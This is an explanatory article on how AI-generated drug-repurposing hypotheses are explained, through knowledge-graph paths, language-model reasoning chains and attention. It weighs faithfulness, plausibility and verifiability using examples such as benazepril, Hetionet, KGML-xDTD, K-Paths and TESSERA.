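# Explaining biomedical discoveries made with language models: knowledge-graph paths, reasoning chains and attention maps

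## Machine-made biomedical hypotheses and what it means to explain one

Biomedical researchers use language models to propose links between drugs, genes and diseases that nobody has reported. Many of these systems also give a reason, such as a chain of known facts that joins the drug to the disease, or a few paragraphs of argument. The general idea goes back to literature-based discovery, the search for new hypotheses in published papers, which Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began in 1986 with an inference about fish oil.

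### Swanson's inference

In Raynaud's disease, cold causes spasms in the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes. Swanson found two unconnected bodies of research relevant to the disease. Papers on diet reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, can make blood less viscous. Papers on Raynaud's reported that some patients have abnormally viscous blood. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help these patients, but apparently nobody had drawn that conclusion.

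*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the general form of these hypotheses, in which one literature establishes that A influences B, another that B influences C, and no paper connects A with C. Swanson and Smalheiser looked for pairs of literatures that do not cite each other and are rarely or never cited together, because a connection between them has probably gone unnoticed. They aimed to identify associations that might be worth investigating, not to prove them, since A may change B too little to matter, or B may be a side effect of C rather than a cause.

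The fish-oil hypothesis held up fairly well when tested. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 46. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, benefited. The trial mainly measured the time to an attack and the blood pressure and blood flow in the finger, so the result supports the link from fish oil (A) to Raynaud's (C) but doesn't show whether viscosity was the reason for it.

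In the usual account, B both led Swanson to the hypothesis and gave sceptical readers an explanation they could look up. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes a search that started from Raynaud's, found a few reports of raised blood viscosity and stiff red cells, and went from those to fish oil. Researchers call this open discovery because only one end is known at the start. In closed discovery, both ends are given and the search is for a B that joins them. But *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* says that Swanson did not use open discovery in this case. If so, he may have started with a hunch and added viscosity afterwards to support it, and the published argument would read the same either way.

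Shared intermediates are common. In the same paper, fish oil came 1,025th when everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's was ranked by the number of shared intermediates, so somebody had to pick it out. Swanson and Smalheiser's software, Arrowsmith, listed the words that occurred in the titles of both literatures, except for a stoplist of about 5,000, and left a person with subject knowledge to decide which words pointed to a real argument.

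They used the method differently in two later cases. Doctors had already reported that women on estrogen replacement had a lower incidence of Alzheimer's disease, and Swanson and Smalheiser offered intermediates, including antioxidant activity, as possible reasons. Clinical evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's, but one overlooked intermediate suggested that it could make patients' cognitive problems worse. So intermediates between the same A and C can imply opposite effects.

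### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph puts findings in a uniform format, so a computer can search for such connections more easily. *Constructing knowledge graphs and their biomedical applications* (Nicholson and Greene, 2020) defines a biomedical knowledge graph as a resource that combines one or more expert-derived sources into a graph, where nodes represent entities such as drugs, genes and diseases, and edges the relations between them. Each edge amounts to a short statement, called a triple, with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "benazeprilat, decreases activity of, angiotensin-converting enzyme". The order usually matters, since a compound can treat a disease but not the reverse.

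A path is a series of triples, each starting with the entity where the last one ended. The first and last entities are its endpoints, and those between them are its intermediates. Swanson's inference is a path of two triples with blood viscosity as the intermediate. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, rebuilt it in roughly this form by running graph algorithms on statements that software had extracted from the literature.

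Triples differ a good deal in how they come about, and an edge on a diagram does not always show which kind it is:

- In expert curation, specialists read papers and record the relations that the papers assert. Nicholson and Greene describe the results as precise but incomplete, because papers appear faster than curators can read them.
- In relation extraction, software finds sentences that assert a relation and converts them into triples. One system in their review matched phrases of the type "Drug in the treatment of Disease". About 90% of what it extracted was right, but it found only 13% of what was there. Other systems find more and make more mistakes.
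- Co-occurrence is the weakest basis. The software counts how often two names turn up in the same sentence or abstract, and adds an edge if they do so more often than chance would predict. A database called DISEASES acquired 543,405 links between diseases and genes in this way. A paper that reports no relation between a gene and a disease also mentions both.

Much of the later work builds on a graph called Hetionet. Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, assembled it from 29 public resources to find new uses for existing drugs. It has 47,031 nodes of 11 types and 2,250,197 edges of 24 types. The 11,571 edges that link a compound to a gene whose protein it binds come from curated databases and carry references to 10,646 publications. This record of where a statement came from is called its provenance.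 Other edges come from high-throughput experiments, which measure thousands of genes at once. A typical path runs from a compound to a gene whose protein it binds, then to a disease associated with that gene.

Short paths also connect all of Hetionet's node types. Of the 66 possible pairings of these types, only 11 have a direct edge between them. Allowing two edges raises the number to 50, and allowing three connects all 66. These counts are for node types, not individual drugs and diseases, but they give an idea of how quickly a search will find some path. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights* notes that Hetionet covers only 137 diseases, while the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue, has more than 9,000.

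Two other graphs come up often. PrimeKG, from a group at Harvard, covers about 17,000 diseases and also draws mainly on existing databases. SemMedDB, from the US National Library of Medicine, consists of triples that a relation-extraction program took from the titles and abstracts in PubMed, the library's index of biomedical papers. A path through SemMedDB therefore depends on how accurately the program extracted relations from individual sentences.

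### What the language model does

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then trained further to answer questions. Its parametric knowledge consists of the facts it learned in training and can reproduce without being given them. In discovery work, a language model can do three jobs. It can propose a link, for instance by naming a disease that a given drug might treat. It can choose the path that best explains the link from the hundreds that a graph may offer. It can also write the explanation, either by turning a path into prose or by composing its own argument. In some systems, one model does all three jobs. In others, a graph algorithm proposes the link and finds the path, and the model only writes the explanation, so that explanation is not evidence of how the link was found.

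### An example: benazepril

Benazepril, an old drug for high blood pressure, is a convenient test case because pharmacologists know its mechanism well. The liver converts it into benazeprilat, which inhibits angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE). ACE produces angiotensin II, which narrows blood vessels. With less angiotensin II, the vessels relax and blood pressure falls.

The mechanism also exists as a path that experts wrote by hand. Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues (2023), in *DrugMechDB*, describe a database of 5,666 such paths, covering 4,583 approved or established uses of drugs. Their curators worked from written accounts of each drug's mechanism, kept the steps in order of cause and effect, left out what did not contribute to the understanding of the drug's action, and merged related steps. Su Lab's *Path ID* page for benazepril, which is one record from this database, has nine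 triples. Five of them make up the shorter route:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Benazepril | has metabolite | Benazeprilat |
| Benazeprilat | decreases activity of | ACE |
| ACE | increases abundance of | Angiotensin II |
| Angiotensin II | causes | Vasoconstriction |
| Vasoconstriction | contributes to | Hypertensive disorder |

The reader has to infer that benazepril lowers blood pressure by combining a "decreases" with the "increases" and "causes" that follow it, because no row states it directly. This inference would be impossible if the graph's edges were labeled only "associated with". The remaining four triples, one of which is only a correlation, describe a second branch in which angiotensin II makes the kidneys retain salt and water.

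Even this path may not fully explain how the drug works. The official label, on DailyMed's *benazepril hydrochloride* page, describes the mechanism as "believed to be primarily" suppression of this hormone system. According to the label, the drug also works in patients with low renin, the enzyme that starts the system. ACE also breaks down bradykinin, which widens blood vessels, and the label leaves open whether a rise in bradykinin contributes to the drug's effect.

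### Faithfulness, plausibility and verifiability

Suppose someone asks a language model what benazepril might treat, and it answers "hypertension" and gives the five steps in the table. There are now two things to explain. One is why the drug lowers blood pressure, and the five steps do that quite well. The other is why the model gave this answer, and on that the five steps may have no bearing. Three properties of an explanation need separate names:

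- **Faithfulness** is the degree to which the explanation reflects what in fact produced the model's answer.
- **Plausibility** is the degree to which it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.
- **Verifiability** is the degree to which someone else can check each step against evidence.

The five steps are plausible to anyone who has taken a pharmacology course, and they are verifiable because each is covered in published research. But they may not be faithful, meaning they may not describe how the model reached its answer. The words "benazepril" and "hypertension" often occur together in labels, textbooks and web pages, so a model can learn to pair them and answer from that association alone. It can then add the mechanism, which it has also learned, without having used it. In that case the explanation would be unfaithful even though every step is correct.

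Language models can describe known drug mechanisms. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026), a study of whether chatbots talk down to users who disclose a disability, reprints a model's textbook-style answer on how ACE inhibitors work. The answer goes from renin to angiotensin II to aldosterone, the hormone behind salt retention, and then to bradykinin. *Knowledge-Augmented Long-CoT Generation for Complex Biomolecular Reasoning* (2025) contains a case closer to discovery, in which the task is to match the ACE inhibitor lisinopril to one of four diseases. The written reasoning works through the mechanism, rules out three diseases and settles on myocardial infarction because it fits both the mechanism and the drug's real clinical uses. If the model could already recall those uses, it may not have needed the mechanism. The text alone cannot show whether it did, so researchers have to alter the path or the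 reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

An explanation can also have some of these properties without the others. A model might answer "hypertension" because the drug's name ends in "-pril", as the names of ACE inhibitors do. An explanation that cited the suffix would be faithful, but no pharmacologist would accept it as a mechanism. Or a model might write that benazepril blocks the effect of adrenaline on the circulation. A lay reader could believe this, since some blood-pressure drugs do work that way. The explanation is also verifiable, because a reader can easily check it, even though the check shows that it is wrong. According to the label text at DrugCentral, animal studies found no interference with adrenaline's effects on the circulation.

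The field has not settled on how to use these terms. In *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, Bertl and Sinno (2026) use "mechanistic plausibility" to mean agreement with the known direction of biological effects, the right tissue and pharmacological logic, a stricter standard than convincing a reader. They rank experimental validation higher still. They also note that European and US drug regulators jointly asked in January 2026 for traceable evidence behind AI-informed decisions in drug development, a request that concerns verifiability more than faithfulness.

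An unfaithful explanation does little harm in the benazepril case, because the answer is known to be right. It can do more harm with a new hypothesis, because a laboratory may rely mostly on the explanation when deciding whether to pay for an experiment. If Swanson reached fish oil by way of viscosity, a reader who refuted the viscosity papers would have removed the grounds for his proposal. But refuting a mechanism that a model added after reaching its hypothesis does not affect the actual basis for that hypothesis, which nobody knows.

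Researchers disagree about how to explain these hypotheses. Some think a path through a knowledge graph is enough, because anyone can trace each step to a source. Others prefer the model's written reasoning, which can weigh evidence and state conditions that a path leaves out. A more sceptical group wants explanations drawn from inside the model, using attention maps, which show how strongly the model weighted each part of its input, or scores for how much each part contributed to the answer. Still others would rather check a claim against independent evidence than ask how the model reached it.

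## The view that a path through a knowledge graph explains a conclusion

Programs that look for new uses of existing drugs often return only a score. Many use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each drug, gene and disease in a graph. The program adjusts these lists until a formula gives high scores to pairs that share an edge, then uses the same formula to score pairs that have no edge yet. Tu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Repurposing using consilience of Knowledge Graph Completion methods*, compare several such methods and note that they do not explain their predictions. Without an explanation, a pharmacologist who doubts a score of 0.93 has no specific reasoning to dispute.

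A reader can dispute individual steps in a path. For example, the drug may bind the protein only at doses no patient could take, or the gene may matter in the liver while the disease is in the brain. Each step also suggests an experiment. If a drug is supposed to work by blocking an enzyme, it should have much less effect in animals that lack the enzyme.

Bertl and Sinno make the fullest case for this view. They want a "pharmacological evidence chain" that runs from a drug to its target, then to a pathway, a phenotype (an observable trait, such as high blood pressure) and a clinical outcome. Each link should carry its source and an estimate of its uncertainty, and the chain can branch off to side effects and contraindications. They contrast this with general-purpose tools such as SHAP and LIME, which rank the parts of a model's input by their influence on the output. An input can rank high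 without giving a pharmacologist any information about causal direction, tissue or safety. For Bertl and Sinno, the chain makes a hypothesis worth an experiment but doesn't prove it.

Sotalol is a beta blocker that doctors prescribe for irregular heartbeat. Tu and colleagues ran seven prediction methods on one large graph, and all seven placed hypertension among the diseases that sotalol might treat, at ranks between 1 and 86. Clinical studies had already found that it lowers blood pressure. Four of the methods used embeddings and gave only the ranking. The other three used paths, which also suggested how the drug might work. Their top paths pointed to potassium channels, to the gene *ADRB1*, which codes for the receptor that beta blockers act on, and to a gene called *FNDC4*. A laboratory could test each of these separately. But the three methods gave different mechanisms for the same question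 on the same graph. Tu and colleagues warn that path-based methods can rest on arbitrarily extracted paths, so the explanation depends a good deal on how a program chooses its paths.

### Counting paths and penalising hubs

Himmelstein and colleagues used Hetionet to predict treatments by counting paths. They sorted the paths by metapath, which is the sequence of node and relation types that a path follows. "Compound binds gene, gene associates with disease" is one metapath, and thousands of individual paths fit it. A plain count favours hubs, because a protein that binds hundreds of drugs will join almost any drug to something. They therefore used the degree-weighted path count, or DWPC. For a compound *c*, a disease *d* and one metapath, it is

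$$\mathrm{DWPC}(c,d)=\sum_{p}\;\prod_{k\in D(p)}k^{-w}$$

The sum runs over all paths *p* of that metapath between *c* and *d*. *D(p)* lists the degrees along the path. Each edge contributes two degrees, one for each of its end nodes, counting only edges of the same type. The exponent *w* sets the size of the penalty. With *w* = 0 every path counts as 1.

Suppose that a drug binds four proteins and a disease has 100 associated genes. Two of the drug's targets lead to the disease. One is a hub, which binds 100 drugs and has links to 25 diseases. The other binds four drugs and has a link to this disease only. With *w* = 0.5, which keeps the arithmetic simple, each path's weight is one divided by the square root of the product of its degrees:

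| Path | Degrees along the path | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hub | 4, 100, 25, 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Through the rare target | 4, 4, 1, 100 | 1,600 | 0.025 |

The DWPC for the pair is 0.026, and nearly all of it comes from the path through the rare target. Matching that path would take 25 paths through such hubs. Penalizing hubs makes sense if a rare connection is a specific one, but less sense if the gene has few edges because hardly anyone has studied it. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

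Himmelstein and colleagues calculated DWPCs for 1,206 metapaths of two to four edges, both on Hetionet and on scrambled copies in which every node kept its number of edges but the edges led to different nodes. For 709 metapaths, the real and scrambled graphs differed by more than chance in how well they separated treatments from non-treatments. The researchers then fitted a regression model to 755 known treatments and 29,044 pairs not known to be treatments, to weight the most useful metapaths. The model ranked drugs in clinical trials for a disease above other drugs 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

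The score in this system is largely a weighted sum over paths, so the program can calculate how much each path contributed. The explanation is therefore about as faithful as it could be, except for the part of the score that comes from how well connected the drug and the disease are in general. For example, regulators approved the antidepressant bupropion for smoking cessation in 1997, after depressed patients taking it happened to smoke less. The model was not trained on this use, but bupropion still ranked ninth among its predictions for nicotine dependence, with 365 supporting paths. Several of the ten strongest paths go through *CHRNA3*, a gene for a nicotine receptor. Bupropion and varenicline, another drug for quitting smoking, both act on this receptor.

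Another of the ten paths shows only that bupropion and varenicline both cause early waking. This is an analogy between two drugs and doesn't describe a mechanism, but analogies were the better predictors. The metapath from a compound to a gene to a disease improved on the scrambled graphs by 14.5 percentage points, compared with 22.8 points for the one from a compound to a chemically similar compound that treats the disease. In the epilepsy predictions, 76% of the support came through drugs that already treat epilepsy, and 22% through genes associated with it. A faithful account of why the model proposed a drug may therefore be only that the drug resembles others that work.

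Of the 100 drugs the model ranked highest for epilepsy, 77 suppress seizures and 15 cause them. Himmelstein and colleagues attribute this to general relation types. Hetionet's "binds" edge covers both drugs that activate a protein and drugs that block it, so a path can be correct at every step and support the opposite conclusion. Cytochrome P450 enzymes, which are hubs in the graph and mainly affect how the body breaks drugs down, still provided 5.6% of the support. Tu and colleagues checked the top predictions for 25 drugs against published research and found more harmful ones from this method than from any of the other six methods.

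The regression must also be trained on known treatments, and many pairs of node types have no comparable data. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights* presents a later method for Hetionet that needs no such training data. It searches for metapaths that connect two nodes more often than expected from their degrees.

### Learning to walk the graph

Counting every path takes too long on a graph with millions of nodes. In reinforcement learning, a program instead starts at the drug, picks one edge after another, and receives a reward that depends on where it ends up. Over many attempts, it becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to rewards. *Explainable drug repurposing via path based knowledge graph completion* (Jiménez, Merino and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the early systems. The general-purpose system MINERVA rewards only arrival at the right answer. PoLo adapts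 it to drugs and adds a reward for paths that resemble a set of trusted metapaths. Few walks reach a correct disease, so the program gets little to learn from, and a walk that does reach one may have followed a route that makes no biological sense.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *KGML-xDTD*, tried to fix both problems with examples. They used a graph with about 3.7 million nodes and 18.3 million edges, after removing every direct edge between a drug and a disease. The final reward is 1 if the walk ends at a disease that the drug is known to treat, and −1 if it doesn't end at a disease. For any other disease, the reward is a separate model's estimated probability of treatment if that model predicts that the drug works, and 0 otherwise. The program also receives smaller rewards along the way for steps that resemble those in 396,705 "demonstration paths", which Ma and colleagues extracted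 from the graph using known drug targets and a measure of how often two concepts appear in the same papers.

As a yardstick they used DrugMechDB, the database of expert-written mechanisms that includes the benazepril path. It held 3,593 paths at the time. Their program could take only three steps, and for just 472 drug–disease pairs did the graph contain a three-step path whose nodes all appeared in the expert version. (The shorter of the two benazepril routes has five steps, so a three-step path would have to skip two intermediates.) They then ranked all the three-step paths for the pairs they had kept for testing:

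| Method | Expert path ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGML-xDTD | 5.9% | 19.3% | 61.3% |
| The same without demonstration paths | 0.8% | 1.7% | 16.0% |

The examples clearly help. A single pair can have more than 3,000 candidate paths, so a place in the top 100 is a fair result for an algorithm. It is less useful to a reader, who will probably look at only the first few. The first path matched the experts' about one time in 17. Some of the paths that didn't match may be valid mechanisms that the curators left out, but this test cannot count them as correct.

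KGML-xDTD also separates the prediction from the explanation. The model that predicts treatments uses embeddings and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it doesn't use the paths. It gave entinostat, a cancer drug, a probability of 0.888 of treating Huntington's disease. The path-finder then supplied a route in which entinostat decreases the activity of the *HDAC1* gene, HDAC1 interacts with histone H4, and histone H4 is associated with Huntington's. Published research supports this route, but refuting the histone step would not change the predicted probability.

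Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, designed a system, REx, that is rewarded for the qualities they wanted in an explanation. It earns one reward for fidelity to the hypothesis and another for relevance, and it can stop early to keep a path simple. It then merges the paths into a small graph and adds general biological categories for context. Experts rated its explanations above those of earlier systems on three benchmarks. Predictive performance remained fairly modest for both REx and its competitors, which Nunes and colleagues take to mean that in many cases no explanation can be found. A system that sometimes returns nothing may be more informative than one that always finds a path, because readers can at least infer from an empty result that the graph offers little support.

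### Giving the paths to a language model

*K-Paths* (Abdullahi, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) finds paths without training, using a standard shortest-path algorithm. The graph is Hetionet plus known drug interactions and treatments, without any direct edge between the two entities in question. The algorithm collects the shortest paths between them, up to three edges long. A filter then drops any path with the same sequence of relations as one already collected. The program turns the remaining paths, up to ten, into sentences such as "Quetiapine binds HTR1A (gene) and HTR1A (gene) associates with Bipolar disorder". A language model reads these sentences and answers the question.

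The table gives results for two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, without special training for the task. The measure is F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds).

| Task | Model | No paths | With paths | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a drug's effect on a disease | 8B | 51.91 | 64.36 | 12.45 |
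| Classify a drug's effect on a disease | 70B | 59.00 | 67.46 | 8.46 |
| Rate the severity of a drug interaction | 8B | 33.34 | 46.76 | 13.42 |
| Rate the severity of a drug interaction | 70B | 40.01 | 46.19 | 6.18 |

(The abstract swaps the two 70B gains.) The conference version, *K-Paths* (2025), adds results for TxGemma 27B, which gained 19.8 points on interaction severity and 4.0 on drug repurposing. Textbook-style definitions of the drugs and diseases barely helped the Llama models that had not been fine-tuned, and sometimes hurt them, so the relations seem to matter. After fine-tuning, though, definitions worked as well as paths or slightly better.

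These gains show that the paths contain useful information, but not that a path is a good explanation or that the model's reasoning followed it. In one of Abdullahi and colleagues' examples, the model corrected its answer about vincristine and muscle cancer after reading two paths, neither of which explains why the drug works. One was that vincristine treats kidney cancer, which resembles muscle cancer. The other was that vincristine lowers the activity of *TP53*, a gene associated with muscle cancer, but *TP53* suppresses tumours, so lowering its activity is an odd way to treat one.

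The filter can also hide relevant proteins. If a drug binds five proteins that are all linked to the disease, the five paths share a relation sequence, and the filter keeps only one. The paths are equally short, so which one it keeps depends on their order in the list, not on biology. Removing the filter lowered F1 on interaction severity by about 7 points, so the filter helps accuracy, but someone planning an experiment might still prefer to see all five paths.

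Other systems ask the language model to write the explanation. In DrugReX, by Huang, Paek and colleagues (2025), the graph comes from 66 million sentences in biomedical papers, and embeddings produce the ranking. For ten candidate Alzheimer's drugs, GPT-4 then wrote a hypothesis about how each might work. Huang and colleagues varied what GPT-4 received, and domain experts rated the results from 1 to 5:

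| What GPT-4 received | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 sentences from papers, behind the graph's edges | 3.7 |
| The same, mixed with unrelated sentences | 3.4 |
| The names of the drug and the disease only | 2.2 |
| Graph relations without the sentences | 1.9 |

The last row casts some doubt on the view that a path is an explanation. Bare relations did no better than no graph (the difference between 1.9 and 2.2 was not significant), and what the experts valued came from the sentences behind the edges. Ten drugs is a small sample, and a better prompt might improve the result for bare relations. Still, the result suggests that a triple such as "phenserine inhibits amyloid beta" leaves out much of what a specialist needs, for instance whether the finding came from cells, mice or patients.

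Sentences don't prevent mistakes in the narration either. For phenserine, GPT-4 wrote that the drug inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase and so might relieve its *decreased* activity in Alzheimer's patients, but an inhibitor would decrease that activity further. The statement still carries a citation. The mistake didn't affect the ranking, which the embeddings had produced before GPT-4 read anything.

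*Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (Wei, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes DrugKLM, a system that makes the language model's narration part of the decision. For each drug and disease, DrugKLM collects up to ten paths from PrimeKG, along with extracts from papers, the drug's official label, and data on the genes and pathways that the drug affects. A language model weighs this evidence in writing and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. Across 12 cancers, drugs with higher scores tended to produce patterns of gene activity associated with longer survival, but the correlation was weak (−0.149 between score and risk of death). It became weaker when Wei and colleagues removed any one kind of evidence, and weaker still when the model had to score without writing out its reasoning. They removed the paths together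 with the labels and extracts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the paths contributed on their own.

### Letting a language model guide the search

All of these systems choose the path by degree, a learned reward or length rather than by biological judgement. In *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs*, Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi (2026) use a language model to make that judgement one step at a time. They reason that language models contain a lot of biological knowledge and judge single steps well, but make more errors as a chain gets longer. Their system, TESSERA, therefore never has the model write a whole mechanism. It searches for paths between a drug and a disease that the user supplies.

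From the current node, the search may follow only edges that exist in the graph, so the language model can choose a poor step but can't invent a connection. The search also may not return to a node already on the path. If there are too many options, a version of PageRank (the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages) keeps those best connected to the disease, and the system adds a few more if an important type of node is missing.

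The model then ranks the legal moves. It compares them in small batches because models are better at picking the best of several options than at grading one in isolation. A sorting procedure combines the batches, and the result is a prior probability for each move.

Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go, decides which moves to explore. It runs many times from the drug outwards and keeps statistics on every move. At each position *s* it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

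$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average rating of the paths that have gone through this move, *P* is the model's prior for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of tries across all moves *b* from the same position. The factor *c* controls how much the search explores. It shrinks as the path gets longer and is larger at positions the search has rarely visited.

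Suppose that *c* is 1 and a position has two moves, which have been tried 16 times in total. Move A has a prior of 0.6, an average rating of 0.2 and 14 tries, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/15 = 0.36. Move B has a prior of 0.3, an average rating of 0.1 and 2 tries, which gives 0.1 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.5. The search tries B next, since two tries are too few to rule it out. As B's count rises, its bonus falls, and the search will keep choosing it only if its ratings are good.

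The ratings also come from a language model. When the search reaches a new position, the model compares the partial path with a few alternatives of similar length and judges what it would add to the complete paths already found. The system converts this judgement into a number between −1 and 1 and adds it to the record of every move that led there, so early steps get some credit for what follows. The step from benazepril to benazeprilat explains almost nothing by itself, but its average rating rises when the paths beyond it reach ACE and angiotensin II. Reaching the disease does not earn a rating by itself. At the end, TESSERA merges all the complete paths into one small graph, which it presents as the explanation.

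Jakhar and colleagues tested it on 15 drug–disease pairs, using GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B in turn as the rater. The first test used a graph made from DrugMechDB, so they could compare each result with the experts' mechanism.

| What they compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Individual edges | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Complete paths, counting only predictions that stay among the experts' nodes | 0.84 | 0.33 |
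| Complete paths, counting all predictions | 0.27 | 0.33 |

TESSERA found most of the experts' entities, and when it used only those entities, it usually connected them as the experts had. But it often included other entities, and nearly three quarters of its complete paths are not in the curated mechanism. It also missed two thirds of the curated paths.

A path can differ from the experts' without being wrong. TESSERA scored zero on complete paths for benazepril, yet its explanation matches the experts' as far as angiotensin II. The experts' path then goes to the kidneys' retention of salt and water, while TESSERA's goes to an earlier stage of the same process, the secretion of the salt-retention hormone aldosterone. TESSERA also inserted a node called "Hypertension" just before "Hypertensive disorder", which explains nothing. A pharmacologist would probably accept the first change and delete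 the second, but exact matching penalises both.

Jakhar and colleagues read 15 of the explanations and found similar differences. Twelve had extra signalling steps, and nine had an extra phenotype like the one for benazepril. They judged the direction of effect to be right in all 15, but no outside pharmacologist checked this.

The test was also easier than real discovery. The graph was made by merging expert mechanisms, so it contains every complete reference answer, and even the incorrect steps come from another drug's real mechanism. Each node has only two outgoing edges on average. Jakhar and colleagues sensibly chose this graph to test the search without penalising it for gaps in the graph's coverage. But their main results for this graph don't include a search without a language model, so it is hard to tell how close a simpler method would have come to the scores of 0.71 and 0.83. All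 15 pairs are established treatments, and they very likely appeared in the models' training data. The study doesn't show what TESSERA returns for a drug that doesn't work.

A second test, closer to real conditions, used the Multiscale Interactome, a graph of drugs, diseases, proteins and biological functions with 29,698 nodes, 921,953 edges and an average of 31 edges leading out of each node. The graph has no reference answers, so language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5, using expert descriptions of each drug's mechanism as a guide. Typical scores were about 3.8 for biological plausibility and 4.2 to 4.5 for fit to the particular drug and disease, but only about 2.4 for conciseness. Searches that used PageRank to rate the paths scored lower on every criterion.

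The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the same three models that had guided the search. Each explanation received the average of the three judges' scores, which dilutes any bias a model has towards its own output. Averaging doesn't correct for shared biases. If all three models are biased towards explanations that name many signalling pathways, for example, the search will favour such explanations and the judges will give them higher scores. The judges' scores agreed very closely (0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this would also happen if the judges shared a bias.

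One result doesn't depend on the judges' scores. When Jakhar and colleagues replaced the language model's ranking of moves with equal probabilities, the explanations had 2.5 times as many paths, and the share of paths made up only of interacting proteins rose from 13% to 39%. Such paths are common in this graph, where 84% of edges join two proteins, but they explain little about how a drug affects a patient. The language model therefore steers the search away from the most generic paths.

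### Several explanations for one pair

Jakhar and colleagues also used this test to examine how much the explanation depends on the model that rates the paths. For each drug and disease, they compared the explanations from each pair of the three models. The graph and the initial ranking of moves stayed the same, so only the rater differed. In 49% of the comparisons, the scores were within half a point of each other but the explanations shared less than half of their edges. In another 11%, both the scores and the edges differed. In the remaining 40%, the two models produced broadly the same explanation.

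Jakhar and colleagues call this mechanistic pluralism, which is plausible. Benazepril lowers blood pressure through both the blood vessels and the kidneys, so two explanations could each follow one route and both be right. Alternatively, the judges may give similar marks to anything that reads like pharmacology. The scores don't show which is true, so pharmacologists would have to read the pairs of explanations that overlap least and judge whether both are correct.

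A knowledge graph allows many explanations for a drug, so it is misleading to call any one of them "the" explanation. The reader sees the ones that a particular method preferred, as with the three different mechanisms for sotalol. This matters most when a laboratory acts on the result. If the laboratory blocks an intermediate and the drug still works, it has ruled out only one route, and the drug may well act through another that the program could have shown instead.

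Bertl and Sinno suggest that developers change the model's random starting point, remove the weakest edges or switch to another version of the graph, then check whether the same core rationale comes back. For benazepril, the steps from the drug to angiotensin II probably would, since TESSERA's match the experts'. TESSERA's steps after angiotensin II already differ from the experts'.

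## The view that the model's written reasoning explains a conclusion

A knowledge-graph path can show that benazeprilat inhibits ACE, but most graphs have no relation for the dose, the type of patient or a conflict between two studies. Prose can express all of these. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) describe a clinical example in which DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, chooses an antibiotic for a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a bladder infection. Its written reasoning rules out doxycycline as unsafe in pregnancy, ampicillin because resistance is common, and ceftriaxone as too broad for a simple infection. The model chooses nitrofurantoin, which is safe in the second trimester. A path from nitrofurantoin to bladder infection would omit almost all of this reasoning.

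On this view, the model's written reasoning is the explanation. An expert can read it like a colleague's notes and object to a particular sentence. Most of the evidence comes from clinical questions, because discovery research has few tests of written reasoning. According to *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026), biologists still lack a standard way to produce or evaluate long reasoning about DNA, RNA and protein sequences.

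### Judging an answer by its reasoning

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, made an early case for this view in medicine. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 518 diagnostic questions in the style of the US licensing exam, without the multiple-choice options. One prompt asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the other four imitated ways doctors think: listing possible diagnoses, matching symptoms to diseases, working through the physiology, and updating probabilities. GPT-4 was right between 72% and 78% of the time with every prompt.

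Savage and colleagues then examined 100 of GPT-4's rationales. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. They concluded that a physician can use the rationale to judge whether to trust the answer, though it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

How much it helps to check a rationale for false logic depends on how often the model is right. If GPT-4 gets 78 of 100 diagnoses right, these rates mean that about 14 right answers and 14 wrong ones come with false logic. A diagnosis with false logic in its rationale is therefore about as likely to be right as wrong, while one without it is right 89% of the time. New drug hypotheses, though, are usually wrong. If only 5 in 100 were right and the same rates held, a hypothesis whose rationale had no false logic would be right 11% of the time.

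Savage and colleagues also concede that GPT-4 may have reached its diagnoses in some other way and then explained them in whatever style the prompt requested. Its similar scores across prompt styles fit that possibility, but they would also occur if the questions didn't contain enough information for a higher score. Prompt style did affect GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell from 46% to 38% when it had to list possible diagnoses first.

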